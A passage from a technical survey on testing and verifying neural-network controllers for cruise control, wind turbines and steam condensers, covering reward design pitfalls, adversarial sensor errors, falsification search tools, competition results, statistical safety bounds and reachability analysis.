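Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, retested the benchmark's fuel controller, turbine and steam condenser. For each of eight requirements, they ran an automated search for violations 30 times. The searches found violations of seven requirements with the classical controllers and five with the learned ones. On average, 26.25 of the 30 searches per requirement succeeded against the classical controllers and 18.25 against the learned ones.

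Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that the search tool works less well on learned controllers. Another possibility is that the learned controllers simply have fewer faults to find, and the success rates alone can't tell the two apart. (A table in the same paper gives eight and six broken requirements instead of seven and five.)

Whether a search finds a violation also depends on the exact requirement. Song and colleagues required the learned condenser controllers to keep the pressure within 0.5 of its target in either direction, and their search never found a violation. Yusuf and Gaaloul required the pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5, a band half as wide, and their searches usually found one.

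In *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026) compared four learned controllers with a linear-quadratic controller, a classical design that minimises a weighted sum of errors and control effort. Their test problems included an underwater vehicle and a small quadrotor, but none of the three applications covered here. The classical controller remained competitive in accuracy and reliability under several conditions, but it became unstable when the tests combined actuator limits with dynamics missing from the model. All four learned controllers stayed stable in those tests.

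That is a real advantage for the networks, although the comparison may overstate it. Agyei and colleagues kept the classical controller's weights the same for every system to avoid favouring it, whereas an engineer would normally tune them for each machine. Neither of these later studies supports a general ranking of learned and classical controllers, so it is more useful to ask how a particular network goes wrong.

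### Several requirements in one reward

Because a reward is summed over time, good behaviour at other times can offset a short breach of a requirement. Suppose a parking controller must stay within 1 metre of its path for 12 seconds, and the reward subtracts the size of the error at each moment. One controller is always 0.3 metres off, for a total penalty of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. Another is 0.1 metres off for 11 seconds and 1.5 metres off for one second, for a total penalty of 1.1 + 1.5 = 2.6. The second controller earns the higher reward, so training favours it even though it breaks the 1-metre limit.

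One of the benchmark's learned parking controllers showed a similar imbalance. It scored well on recovery after leaving its half-metre target band, but it broke the 1-metre hard safety limit, so Song and colleagues concluded that it was not reliable.

Larger penalties help, but if the penalty is very large, the network may learn to avoid the task altogether.

### Safety by inaction

If violations are penalized heavily and progress earns little reward, a network can learn to stay safe by doing nothing. The benchmark has no measured example of this, since all of its learned controllers passed the liveness test, which was very easy.

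A cruise control design by Ben Othmane and colleagues shows how a safety mechanism can introduce the problem. They added a machine-learning detector to a PID controller to protect it against false speed readings. The detector triggers emergency braking when it finds an attack. This worked in their simulation, and the gap to the car ahead kept growing. They also proved that the car avoids a collision if the detector is perfectly accurate and braking, once triggered, never switches off.

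That last assumption is a problem if the detector is imperfect. Suppose the detector checks once a second and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks. Half of all cars would begin an emergency stop within 69 seconds, even without an attack. The proof would still hold for the car ahead, but the car behind would be in danger. A liveness requirement would reveal this fault immediately.

### Rare failures and average scores

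Training and testing both tend to use averages over many runs, which rare failures barely affect. If a controller crashes on average once in every 1,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of containing no crash.

Prebet and colleagues trained a network to drive on a single-lane highway and recorded no crashes in 1,000 test runs. A verification program that examines whole regions of inputs instead of individual runs then led them to 538 crash cases in the simulator's default traffic and 3,593 in a version with braking. For an improved network, there were 4,852 and 8,713 crash cases, respectively.

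These counts depend on how the program divides up the inputs, so they aren't probabilities, and the improved network isn't necessarily more dangerous on the road. Still, ordinary testing had missed thousands of crash cases, any one of which disproves a claim that the network never crashes.

### Conditions absent from training

A network's commands are hard to predict outside its training conditions.

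*Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) tested how sensor noise affects a learned controller that steers an electric vehicle along a path. Its training included noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. In tests, the controller performed normally up to that level and deteriorated sharply beyond 0.05. Typical sensors are more accurate than that, according to the study, so the weakness might never appear in normal use. A damaged or dirty sensor could still expose it.

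Unfamiliar conditions don't always cause problems, though. When the same study added hills with slopes of up to 3 degrees, which none of the controllers had in their models, the learned controller's path error hardly changed, from 0.314 to 0.311 metres. The MPC's error rose from 0.474 to 0.524 metres. Feedback can correct many unfamiliar disturbances, as long as they don't move the plant too far from familiar states.

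A list of the conditions a network was trained on is useful evidence, but engineers can't rely on it to determine where the network is safe. They also have to test beyond the training data to find out how quickly performance falls off. For a car, that might mean testing with a heavier load, worn brakes or a lead car that brakes harder than any in the data.

### False sensor readings

Engineers often model sensor errors as random noise, which tends to cancel out over time. Errors that persist, or that affect several sensors in a consistent way, are more dangerous.

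Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained a neural network to find sensor errors that reduce a wind farm's power output. They simulated two turbines, one behind the other, with a learned controller that adjusts their yaw every 10 seconds to increase that output. The attacking network received the true measurements and could corrupt the ones sent to the controller. Its reward was the negative of the controller's.

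The attacks had limits, which the researchers chose to keep the errors physically plausible:

| Measurement | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Wind speed | 4 m/s |
| Wind direction | 10° |
| Yaw | 20° |
| Turbine power | 0.5 MW |

Each error could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so the attacker had to build it up gradually. With a controller trained on ordinary random noise and constant offsets, the farm produced 39 percent less power in the worst case than it would have with both turbines pointed into the wind. With a controller trained in alternating rounds against attackers, it still produced 7.9 percent more than that baseline in the worst case.

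In one attack, the rear turbine's power reading fell to zero, and the controller trained only with noise commanded yaw angles so extreme that Quick and colleagues think they would probably break a real turbine. That may be a worse consequence than the lost power. A fixed limit on yaw would prevent such a command whatever the false readings were. The conventional optimiser in the same study could do no worse than ordinary operation, because the researchers had deliberately limited how an attack could affect it.

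Training against attackers also made some of the later controllers perform worse with correct readings. This is called catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older skills. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary a lot between training runs. They also tested only winds of 6 to 7 m/s without turbulence, so the 7.9 percent figure is evidence that the method can work, but a real farm may not see the same result.

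In cruise control, the danger depends on which reading is wrong. In *TRACER*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of each measurement error by multiplying it by the controller's sensitivity to that measurement. The car-following law that Shang and Wang took from commercial cars gives a rough idea of the size of these effects. If the radar overstates the gap by 5 metres, this adds 0.053 × 5 = 0.27 m/s² to the car's acceleration. If it overstates the lead car's speed by 5 m/s, this adds 0.293 × 5 = 1.5 m/s², over five times as much.

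Yang and colleagues warn that a controller trained mainly on normal driving may generalise poorly to readings produced by an attack, which can combine speeds and distances that never occur together in normal driving. A learned controller's sensitivity to errors also varies with operating conditions, so it may respond mildly to a 5-metre error at one speed and violently to the same error at another.

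Classical controllers are vulnerable too. The PID controller that Ben Othmane and colleagues attacked used a Kalman filter, which smooths noisy measurements by moving its estimate only part of the way towards each new reading. This removes random errors but only delays the effect of a constant one. If the filter moves 20 percent of the way with each reading and an attacker adds 5 m/s to every speed reading, the estimate is wrong by about 4.5 m/s after ten readings. In their simulation, the gap to the car ahead first widened under the attack, then collapsed almost to zero.

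Some learned driving controllers have failed after very few false readings. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker to corrupt observations at critical moments. In most of their tests, it caused collisions more than 90 percent of the time by corrupting at most three observations. Collisions can also happen without an attacker. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) describes a simulated merge in which a random fault shifted another car's apparent position. The learned controller did not slow down, and the cars collided two time steps later.

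### Oscillating commands

A car can oscillate, as a grid inverter can, if its network responds too strongly to small errors. The car brakes a little too hard, the gap opens, the network accelerates to close it, and the car has to brake again. A reward based only on distance and speed may barely penalise this. Song and colleagues added a small penalty based on the previous command to keep the output of the benchmark's fuel controller steady.

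The benchmark's clearest measured violations, however, came from classical controllers. The PID controllers for the steam condenser and the water tank produced oscillating signals, and sudden overshoots broke hard safety limits. The learned controllers for the same systems gave steadier commands. Yusuf and Gaaloul's search took 0.2 seconds on average to find a violation by the condenser's PID controller, compared with 59 to 86 seconds for the learned ones. The PID controllers were plainly worse as tested, though better tuning might have fixed them.

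Some network designs make switching unavoidable. The highway network that Prebet and colleagues trained can only brake fully, coast or accelerate fully, so it has to alternate between these commands to follow a car whose speed changes gently. The gap may stay safe, so checking a distance requirement alone would not reveal the switching, though the passengers and the driver behind would notice it immediately. Engineers can detect it by adding a requirement that limits how fast the command may change or how often it may change sign.

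### Acting too late

A car can enter the losing set long before it breaks any limit. Blocking only the commands that lead directly to an unsafe state is therefore not enough, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*.

If the research model's car were travelling at 30 m/s, coasted for one second and then braked at 3 m/s², it would stop after 180 metres, ignoring brake lag. This would be enough to avoid a stationary car 190 metres ahead. If it instead accelerated at 2 m/s² for that first second, it would need 202 metres to stop. It would hit the stationary car at 8.4 m/s after braking for 7.9 seconds, even though every command in those 7.9 seconds was correct.

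Test logs are easy to misread because the faulty command can come well before the crash. An engineer who looks only at the last few seconds sees the network braking as hard as possible, and may blame the brakes or the test. In one failed run in the study by Prebet and colleagues, braking earlier would have prevented the crash. To find the faulty command, engineers have to work backwards through the run to the last moment at which a different command would have kept the car safe.

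Training a network to maximize average reward encourages it to act late, because waiting is often the better choice. When a lead car slows down, it may soon speed up again, and braking early would only have lost time. If this happens often enough in training, the network learns to wait, and it then brakes too late in the rare case where the lead car keeps slowing down.

### Evidence from the field

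Nearly all of these cases come from simulations. The main public evidence from real roads comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates driver-assistance systems after crashes. Its investigations seldom show whether a learned controller was at fault.

NHTSA began investigating Ford's BlueCruise in 2024, after two fatal night-time crashes in which cars using the system hit stationary vehicles. When it escalated the case in January 2025, it reported that Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore stationary objects at 62 mph (100 km/h) and above, to avoid braking for false detections. Engineers wrote that rule, which resembles the exemption for stationary objects in the ISO standard, so the rule is not evidence about learned control.

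Tesla's supervised driving system relies far more on learning. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, into cars that ran red lights or drove into the wrong lane. NHTSA can open an investigation without having found a defect. The opening documents describe what the cars did but don't separate learned perception from learned control, and a single network that turns images into commands may have no clear boundary between the two. These cases are a good reason to worry about the whole system, but they don't show a controller failing on correct inputs.

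For turbines and grids, there seems to be no public report of an accident or blackout that investigators blamed on a neural-network controller. This is only weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because so few have run outside simulation. According to Electronics360, a trade publication, the usual practice in wind energy is to train controllers in a simulator and test them thoroughly before any field deployment. Engineers therefore have to look for most failures in simulation.

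## Falsification: searching for a violation

The basic falsification method treats the controller as a black box, so engineers can run the same search for violations on a PID controller, an MPC or a neural network. They need only a simulator and a formula in signal temporal logic.

### The algorithm

The search is a loop:

1. Write the input signal as a list of numbers. In cruise control the input is the lead car's acceleration, and each number might fix it for five seconds. For a turbine the input is the wind speed.
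2. Simulate the closed loop with that input.
3. Compute the robustness of the run.
4. If the robustness is negative, stop and report the input.
5. Otherwise, let an optimiser propose a new input from the scores so far and go back to step 2. Give up when the budget of simulations runs out.

For example, a simple controller might copy the lead car's acceleration two seconds late. Both cars start at 30 m/s, 57 metres apart, which is 5 metres more than the research model requires. The input to the ten-second run is two numbers, the lead car's acceleration in the first five seconds and in the last five. The optimiser first tries (−1, 0), so the lead car brakes gently and then holds its speed. It then tries (−1, −1).

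| Second | Margin in iteration 1 (m) | Margin in iteration 2 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | −1.8 |

In the first run, the margin reaches its minimum of 1.0 metre shortly before second 6, so the robustness is 1.0 and the search continues. In the second run, the robustness is −1.8 and the search stops. If the optimiser had tried (−1, +1) instead, the robustness would have risen to 1.1, a sign that it was moving in the wrong direction.

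Real searches involve more numbers. The turbine benchmark runs for 630 seconds, so setting a new wind speed every five seconds means choosing 126 values. Even if the wind could only be weak or strong in each interval, there would be about 10³⁸ combinations, so the optimiser can try only a small fraction of them. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (Sato, Waga and Hasuo, 2020) describes one popular optimiser, CMA-ES. It draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best-scoring ones, moves and reshapes the distribution to fit them, and draws again.

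### The 2022 results

Song and colleagues tested their benchmark with four search methods from two established tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo. They ran 30 trials of each method on each controller, with up to 300 simulations per trial. The table shows how many trials found a violation of the cruise-control distance requirement. The learned controllers are named after the reinforcement-learning algorithms that trained them.

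| Cruise controller | Nelder–Mead (Breach) | CMA-ES (Breach) | Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | SOAR (S-TaLiRo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (MPC) | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All four controllers, including the MPC, can therefore violate the hard safety requirement, although none did in the benchmark's random simulations. Violations were by far the hardest to find for the DDPG network. The four methods together found two in nearly 36,000 simulations.

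The numbers in the table measure how easily a particular method finds a violation, and they change with the method. They therefore don't rank the controllers by safety or show that TD3 is 25 times as dangerous as DDPG. Simulated annealing found a violation once for DDPG and never for TD3, which reverses the order. SOAR found no violations in any of the four controllers.

However, SOAR broke the classical turbine controller in all 30 trials, as did Nelder–Mead, according to the benchmark's results page, *RQ2*. CMA-ES, the best method against the classical cruise controller, never broke the turbine controller. Song and colleagues found no method that could break every controller that some other method had broken, so it makes sense to run several.

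None of the four methods found a violation by either learned turbine controller. This is limited evidence that the networks are safe, because Song and colleagues tested only the blade-pitch limit, which a bad torque network can easily meet, and the benchmark's records are inconsistent about whether these networks violated it in random runs.

The choice of limit affects the cruise-control results too. A success rate counts a one-centimetre breach at a distance of 50 metres the same as a crash. Anyone repeating the experiment should report the lowest robustness found alongside the number of successes, and ideally run a second search on the gap itself.

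### Why networks can be hard to search

Hill climbing works when a slightly more dangerous input gets a slightly lower score. With a neural-network controller, this can fail to hold. For example, a network might coast until its margin falls to 2 metres and then brake fully, at 3 m/s². If both cars start at the same speed with a margin of 5 metres, the lowest margin is 2 metres whether the lead car brakes at 1 m/s² or 2 m/s². The score stays flat until the lead car brakes at about 2.9 m/s², so the optimiser has no slope to follow among the gentler inputs. At 3.5 m/s², the following car violates the requirement in about three and a half seconds.

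A tiny change in the input can also make the score jump, for example by flipping one of the network's commands from coasting to full braking. The *RQ2* page suggests that learned controllers create more local minima, where every small change raises the score, and more points where the slope is undefined.

This explanation is plausible, but the 2022 results only partly support it. For two of the three learned engine-fuel controllers, Nelder–Mead found a violation in all 30 trials, after six or seven simulations on average. It never found one for the classical controller. Song and colleagues conclude that falsification is not effective enough for learned controllers, but this is open to the same doubt as Yusuf and Gaaloul's similar conclusion, because some of the networks with no detected violation may have had none.

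Requirements that mix units cause trouble with any controller. Sato and colleagues give the example of a gearbox requirement that covers engine speed, road speed and gear. Early in a search, the engine speed may miss its target by thousands, the road speed by tens and the gear by one or two. As with frequency and voltage on a grid, the smallest value decides the score. Misses count as negative, so the engine speed has the smallest value and hides the other two. Researchers call this the scale problem.

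For a turbine in a steady 16 m/s wind, the pitch is about 2.1° below its limit and the torque is roughly 4,400 newton-metres below its limit. The search scores "pitch within limit and torque within limit" by the smaller of these two numbers, which is the pitch margin, so the torque hardly affects the search until it comes within about 2 newton-metres of its limit. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.15 for pitch and 0.09 for torque, so the search then minimises the torque margin instead.

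Engineers can also split an "always A and B" requirement and search for a violation of each part separately. Splitting doesn't work for "always A or B", because a violation has to break both parts at the same moment. ForeSee, one of the tools in the ARCH competition, handles such formulas by choosing which part to score at each stage, so it never has to compare quantities in different units, such as degrees and newton-metres.

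Mixed units can also end a search too early. The first cruise-control requirement in *Benchmarks* joins the distance rule to a speed limit of 30 m/s. A car at 29.9 m/s with 5 metres of spare distance scores 0.1, its margin on speed. The search may find a run at 30.1 m/s, report a violation and stop before it has tested the distance rule.

### Looking inside the network

Robustness depends only on what the machine does, so it doesn't show whether the tests have exercised most of the network or just the same small part repeatedly. Software testers address a similar problem by measuring coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. For networks, the simplest equivalent counts a neuron (one unit of the network) as covered once its output exceeds a threshold. A handful of inputs can often cover every neuron this way, so the measure is too easy to satisfy.

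A controller also runs thousands of times in a row, and the order matters. In *FalsifAI* (2023), Zhang, Lyu and colleagues therefore define eight coverage criteria that take time into account. Some require a neuron to stay active for a set duration. Another, explained in Lyu's *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), covers a neuron if its output rises by more than a threshold h within an interval. With h = 0.5, successive outputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 would cover the neuron, but a constant 0.9 would not.

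The search has two loops. The outer loop looks for inputs that increase coverage and puts them in a queue. The inner loop takes an input from the queue and runs an ordinary search near it for inputs with lower robustness. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, calls this the first coverage-guided falsification method for systems with neural-network controllers.

Zhang and colleagues tested FalsifAI on 18 networks in three systems, with six requirements. On six cruise-control networks, with 30 trials each, it succeeded clearly more often than Breach and S-TaLiRo. They also compared it with a version that ignores the network and only spreads its tests across the possible inputs. FalsifAI did about as well as that version or better. Much of the gain over the older tools may therefore come from exploring more widely, and a smaller share from looking at neurons.

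Other researchers build a substitute that takes less computation to run, and search that. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, replace the network with a small program that behaves similarly. On eight control systems, their success rate was 83.5 percent higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, and they found a first violation 12.8 times as fast. Mosaic uses a simplified model of the system to guide its search, and performed best in 13 of 16 problems, according to its results page, *rq3 falsification*. In both cases, the new method's developers ran the comparison.

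### The ARCH competitions

The yearly ARCH competition is better for comparing tools, because since 2021 the organisers have rerun the reported inputs to check that they break the requirement. However, its results don't show which tool is now best on the turbine. The turbine is missing from the benchmark lists in *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024), *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) and *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). The organisers had already exempted it from checking in 2021 because of doubts about its wind input.

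The figures in *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) predate that warning. They give the average number of simulations that four of the tools needed to find a violation by the classical turbine controller.

| Requirement | Breach | FalStar | ARIsTEO | zlscheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade pitch | 3 | 4 | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| Generator torque | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Rotor speed | 3 | 2 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
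| Pitch error | 30 | 2 | 1.0 | never |

Breach found a violation in the wind turbine after only three simulations, so it hardly had to search. It began by trying inputs made only of extreme values. According to the report, success in under 100 simulations suggests that a problem is easy. The violation was probably so easy to find because the rules let the wind speed double instantly.

Two of the remaining benchmarks have neural-network controllers. In one, a network holds a magnet at a requested height above an electromagnet, and the magnet must settle near each new height soon after the request changes. In 2026, each tool had ten trials and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. When the input had to consist of three constant heights, every method in this table found a violation in all ten trials.

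| Search method | Average simulations to a violation |
|---|---|
| ATheNA | 53 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo (ConBO-LS) | 76 |
| ForeSee | 127 |
| ARIsTEO | 129 |
| GLLMPro | 158 |
| Random inputs | 277 |

The organisers' check did not confirm the ATheNA and ARIsTEO results. ATheNA's developers also helped its search by studying each model and writing a hint by hand. When each tool could use its own input format, random inputs needed 39 simulations on average, compared with 73 for ForeSee and 367 for Ψ-TaLiRo. Anyone reporting results for a more sophisticated search should therefore also report results for random testing.

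GLLMPro, a new method, gives a language model (OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025) the requirement and the scores so far, and asks it for promising inputs. On a version of the magnet requirement that tolerates larger errors, and so is harder to violate, GLLMPro found a violation in all ten trials, using 170 simulations on average. ForeSee found one in five trials and Ψ-TaLiRo in none. The prompts kept the original signal names and the benchmark has been public for years, so it may have been in the model's training data, and a fair test would use an unpublished controller.

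The other benchmark is a steam condenser with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. In 2026, no tool that reported results found a violation. Yet in 2020, with the same published requirement and input range, zlscheck found one in all 50 trials, after about two simulations on average. It computes how the score changes with each input number (the gradient), so it can move the inputs in a direction that lowers the score instead of guessing one. S-TaLiRo also succeeded in all 50 trials that year, using a similar gradient-based search. The tools that used gradients either did not take part in 2026 or ran without them.

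### "No violation found, therefore safe"

People seldom write this argument out in full. It needs four premises:

1. The formula describes the harm that people want to avoid.
2. The simulator behaves like the real machine.
3. The list of numbers can express every input that matters.
4. If a violation existed, the search would have found it.

Searching can never establish the first two, and the way engineers define the input can undermine the third. If each number in the input fixes the lead car's acceleration for five seconds, the search can never try braking for just one second. In 2020, Breach found no violation for the steam condenser in any of its trials. Ernst and colleagues report that it found one in 48 of 50 trials a year later, after its developers switched to inputs made of repeated pulses.

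The condenser refutes the last premise most directly. Someone who read only the 2026 results might conclude that it was safe, even though other tools had found a violation six years earlier. A failed search is still some evidence of safety, and it is stronger if the same search has found known faults in similar controllers, but it doesn't give a probability that the controller is safe.

### Putting a number on a clean result

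Random testing can put an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If each run has a chance p of a violation, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean runs, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of runs would break the requirement. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean runs, which at 50 seconds each is almost five years of simulated driving.

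The formula assumes that engineers draw the test runs independently from the conditions the car will meet. A falsification search instead chooses each input based on the earlier scores, so 300 simulations without a violation in the 2022 benchmark do not give the 1 percent bound. The bound also weakens if the test conditions are too mild. If some situations are up to ten times as common on the road as in the tests, the true rate could be up to ten times the bound.

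Part-X, an optional search method in Ψ-TaLiRo, looks for violations and also bounds how common they are. It divides the space of inputs into regions, fits a statistical model of the robustness in each one, and estimates what share of all inputs break the requirement. In one benchmark, five cars in a line must all stay more than 7.5 metres apart. Khandait and colleagues report that Part-X found violations in nine of ten trials with one input format and in all ten with the other. In both cases, its 95 percent upper bound on the share of violating inputs was zero to the precision given. The true share may be too small to show at that precision, or the statistical model may fit badly, so an upper bound of zero does not mean that there are no violations. The bound also applies to the share of possible inputs, not to how often those inputs occur on the road, where violating inputs may be more common.

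Conformal prediction makes weaker assumptions. An engineer runs the closed loop many times, sorts the runs by robustness, and uses a low value from the list as a lower bound for the next run. If the second-lowest value from 199 runs is 0.8 metres, the next run has at least a 99 percent chance of keeping a margin of at least 0.8 metres. This is because the new run is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of all 200, so it has at most a 2 in 200 chance of being among the two worst.

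This works for any network and any plant, however complicated. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) uses it to give a statistical guarantee for a network that steers a simple simulated car to a target around unsafe areas. But the new run must come from the same conditions as the earlier ones, and new tyres, a different city or an attacker who chooses the inputs would break that assumption. The 99 percent is also an average over all the sets of 199 runs that the engineer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a bound that is too optimistic.

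Even a valid 99 percent guarantee is weak for a machine that runs all day. An hour of driving contains 72 runs of 50 seconds. If each run independently has a 1 percent chance of breaking the distance requirement, about half of hour-long drives will include a violation.

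## Proof for limited time: computing every reachable state

A closed loop has infinitely many possible runs, so no tool can simulate them all. Reachability analysis instead moves a whole set of starting states forward in time at once to compute the reachable set, which is all the states the closed loop can enter from them. If the reachable set contains no forbidden state up to a chosen end time, called the horizon, every run from those starting states satisfies the requirement until then.

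Computing this set exactly is rarely practical. Many of these networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on/off combinations. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) cites a proof that the problem is NP-complete even for a network that runs only once, with no plant attached, so no known method solves every case quickly.

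Tools therefore compute a larger, simpler set, called an over-approximation, which must contain every true state. If the set missed a state that leads to a crash, the tool could wrongly report that the car was safe. At each step, the tool bounds where every state in the current set can go next, so if the current set contains every possible state, the new set contains every possible next state. Because the approximation can only add states, the tool may fail to prove a true requirement but cannot prove a false one.

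### One step by hand

Suppose a car follows another that holds its speed. Two numbers describe the situation, the gap d in metres and the closing speed c in metres per second. Once a second, a tiny network with two ReLU units, h₁ and h₂, chooses the acceleration a:

h₁ = max(0, c − 5)

h₂ = max(0, 50 − d)

a = −0.4·h₁ − 0.2·h₂

The plant's equations, which ignore the change of speed within each second, are

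next gap = d − c

next closing speed = c + a

The car starts with a gap of 48 to 52 metres and a closing speed of 8 to 10 m/s. Interval arithmetic works out the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn:

1. c − 5 lies between 3 and 5, so h₁ does too.
2. 50 − d lies between −2 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2.
3. The acceleration lies between −0.4·5 − 0.2·2 = −2.4 and −0.4·3 − 0 = −1.2.
4. The next gap lies between 48 − 10 = 38 and 52 − 8 = 44.
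5. The next closing speed lies between 8 − 2.4 = 5.6 and 10 − 1.2 = 8.8.

Every car in the starting set ends up within these ranges, but the last range is too wide. The value 5.6 combines a closing speed of 8 with braking of 2.4, but the network commands that braking only at a closing speed of 10, and no car can be closing at both speeds at once.

Repeating the calculation makes the error grow. The table compares the intervals with the true ranges.

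| Second | Gap, by intervals (m) | Gap, true range (m) | Closing speed, by intervals (m/s) | Closing speed, true range (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 to 52 | 48 to 52 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| 1 | 38 to 44 | 38 to 44 | 5.6 to 8.8 | 6.4 to 8.0 |
| 2 | 29.2 to 38.4 | 30.4 to 37.2 | 1.7 to 7.4 | 3.8 to 5.2 |
| 3 | 21.8 to 36.7 | 26.2 to 32.3 | −3.4 to 5.0 | 0.2 to 2.3 |

If the gap must stay at least 25 metres for three seconds, the car meets the requirement with 1.2 metres to spare. But the computed intervals include a gap of 21.8 metres, so the tool can only return "unknown".

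### Remembering the links between variables

The remedy is to carry formulas from step to step instead of separate ranges. The first unit is on throughout the starting set, so h₁ is simply c − 5, and the next closing speed becomes

c − 0.4·(c − 5) − 0.2·h₂ = 0.6·c + 2 − 0.2·h₂.

Now c appears only once, and the formula gives 6.4 to 8.0, the true range.

The second unit is harder because it switches on partway through the starting set, at a gap of 50 metres. Li and colleagues describe the usual solution, linear relaxation, which encloses the bent curve between two straight lines. If z = 50 − d lies between −2 and 2, then max(0, z) lies between 0 and (z + 2)/2. These lines keep h₂ linked to the gap, but the upper line is up to 1 too high and the lower line up to 2 too low. Splitting the starting set at 50 metres removes this error because the unit is then either on or off throughout each half.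 Branch-and-bound automates the splitting and applies it only to the parts that are still inconclusive.

Splitting takes more computation as the number of variables grows. Halving the range of each variable gives 64 boxes for six variables and 4,096 for twelve. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) contains the latest results from the yearly ARCH competition's category for closed loops with neural-network controllers. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, the tool CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes to verify the controller.

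The shape of the set matters too. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box that contains it has twice its area. If a tool draws a new box after every such turn, the area is about a thousand times too large after ten turns. This growth is called the wrapping effect. CORA, another tool in the competition, reduces it by using sets that can tilt and bend.

Some networks are also easier to verify than others. Two networks in the competition steer the same simulated robot around an obstacle. CORA verified the one trained on whole sets of states in 2.3 seconds, but took 412 seconds for the one trained in the ordinary way.

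Tools can also work backwards from a violation. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute the states from which a given network might lead the plant into a forbidden state, and combine this with the forward calculation. This set resembles the losing set but is usually larger, because it also includes states from which a better controller could have avoided the violation.

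### Checking the network alone

Many verification tools examine only the network. They can prove that it follows a rule such as "if the gap is under 40 metres and the closing speed is over 5 m/s, brake at 2 m/s² or more". This helps catch absurd commands, but it can't establish safety because the check doesn't include how the car moves. A car closing at 15 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop closing the gap, so it could still crash from 40 metres away even if the network followed the rule.

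A closed-loop proof has to follow the repeated exchange between network and plant, which limits the size of the network. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the networks in the 2026 competition have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, while tools that check a network without the plant can handle some much larger ones.

### The cruise-control instance

The competition's cruise-control problem has six state variables, which are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The acceleration a of either car follows its command a_c with a lag, and air drag slows it slightly:

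rate of change of a = −2·a + 2·a_c − 0.0001·v²

| At the start | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (m/s) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 |

The lead car then brakes suddenly, with a constant command of −2 m/s². The network has five layers of 20 units and sets the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For 5 seconds, or 50 commands, the gap must stay at or above 10 + 1.4·v, the research model's usual time-gap distance.

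All four tools in the 2026 competition verified this. The 2023 times come from Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*.

| Tool | Time in 2023 (s) | Time in 2026 (s) |
|---|---|---|
| immrax | did not take part | 0.12 |
| JuliaReach | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| CROWN-Reach | did not take part | 2.92 |
| CORA | 5.70 | 3.18 |

The problem was therefore already easy for two of these tools three years ago, because even a controller that never brakes would pass. The starting gap is at least 79 metres and the required distance is about 52. According to the equations, if the following car ignored the lead car and held 30.2 m/s, the gap would still be about 67 metres after 5 seconds, when the check ends. The car would break the requirement about 1.6 seconds later and crash roughly 10 seconds after the lead car began to brake.

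The result is a proof about this network, but weak evidence that the network brakes well. It also covers only one fairly gentle manoeuvre by the lead car. A more demanding version would start the cars closer together, let the lead car brake at any rate up to 7 m/s², and run until both cars had stopped.

The fastest time in the table, from immrax, is also for a slightly different closed loop. immrax models a network that updates its command continuously, whereas the other tools model one that holds each command for 0.1 seconds. This difference can change the result, as it did for a simple pendulum in the same competition. The other three tools proved that the controller meets the requirement, but immrax found a violation because the controller fails when it acts continuously.

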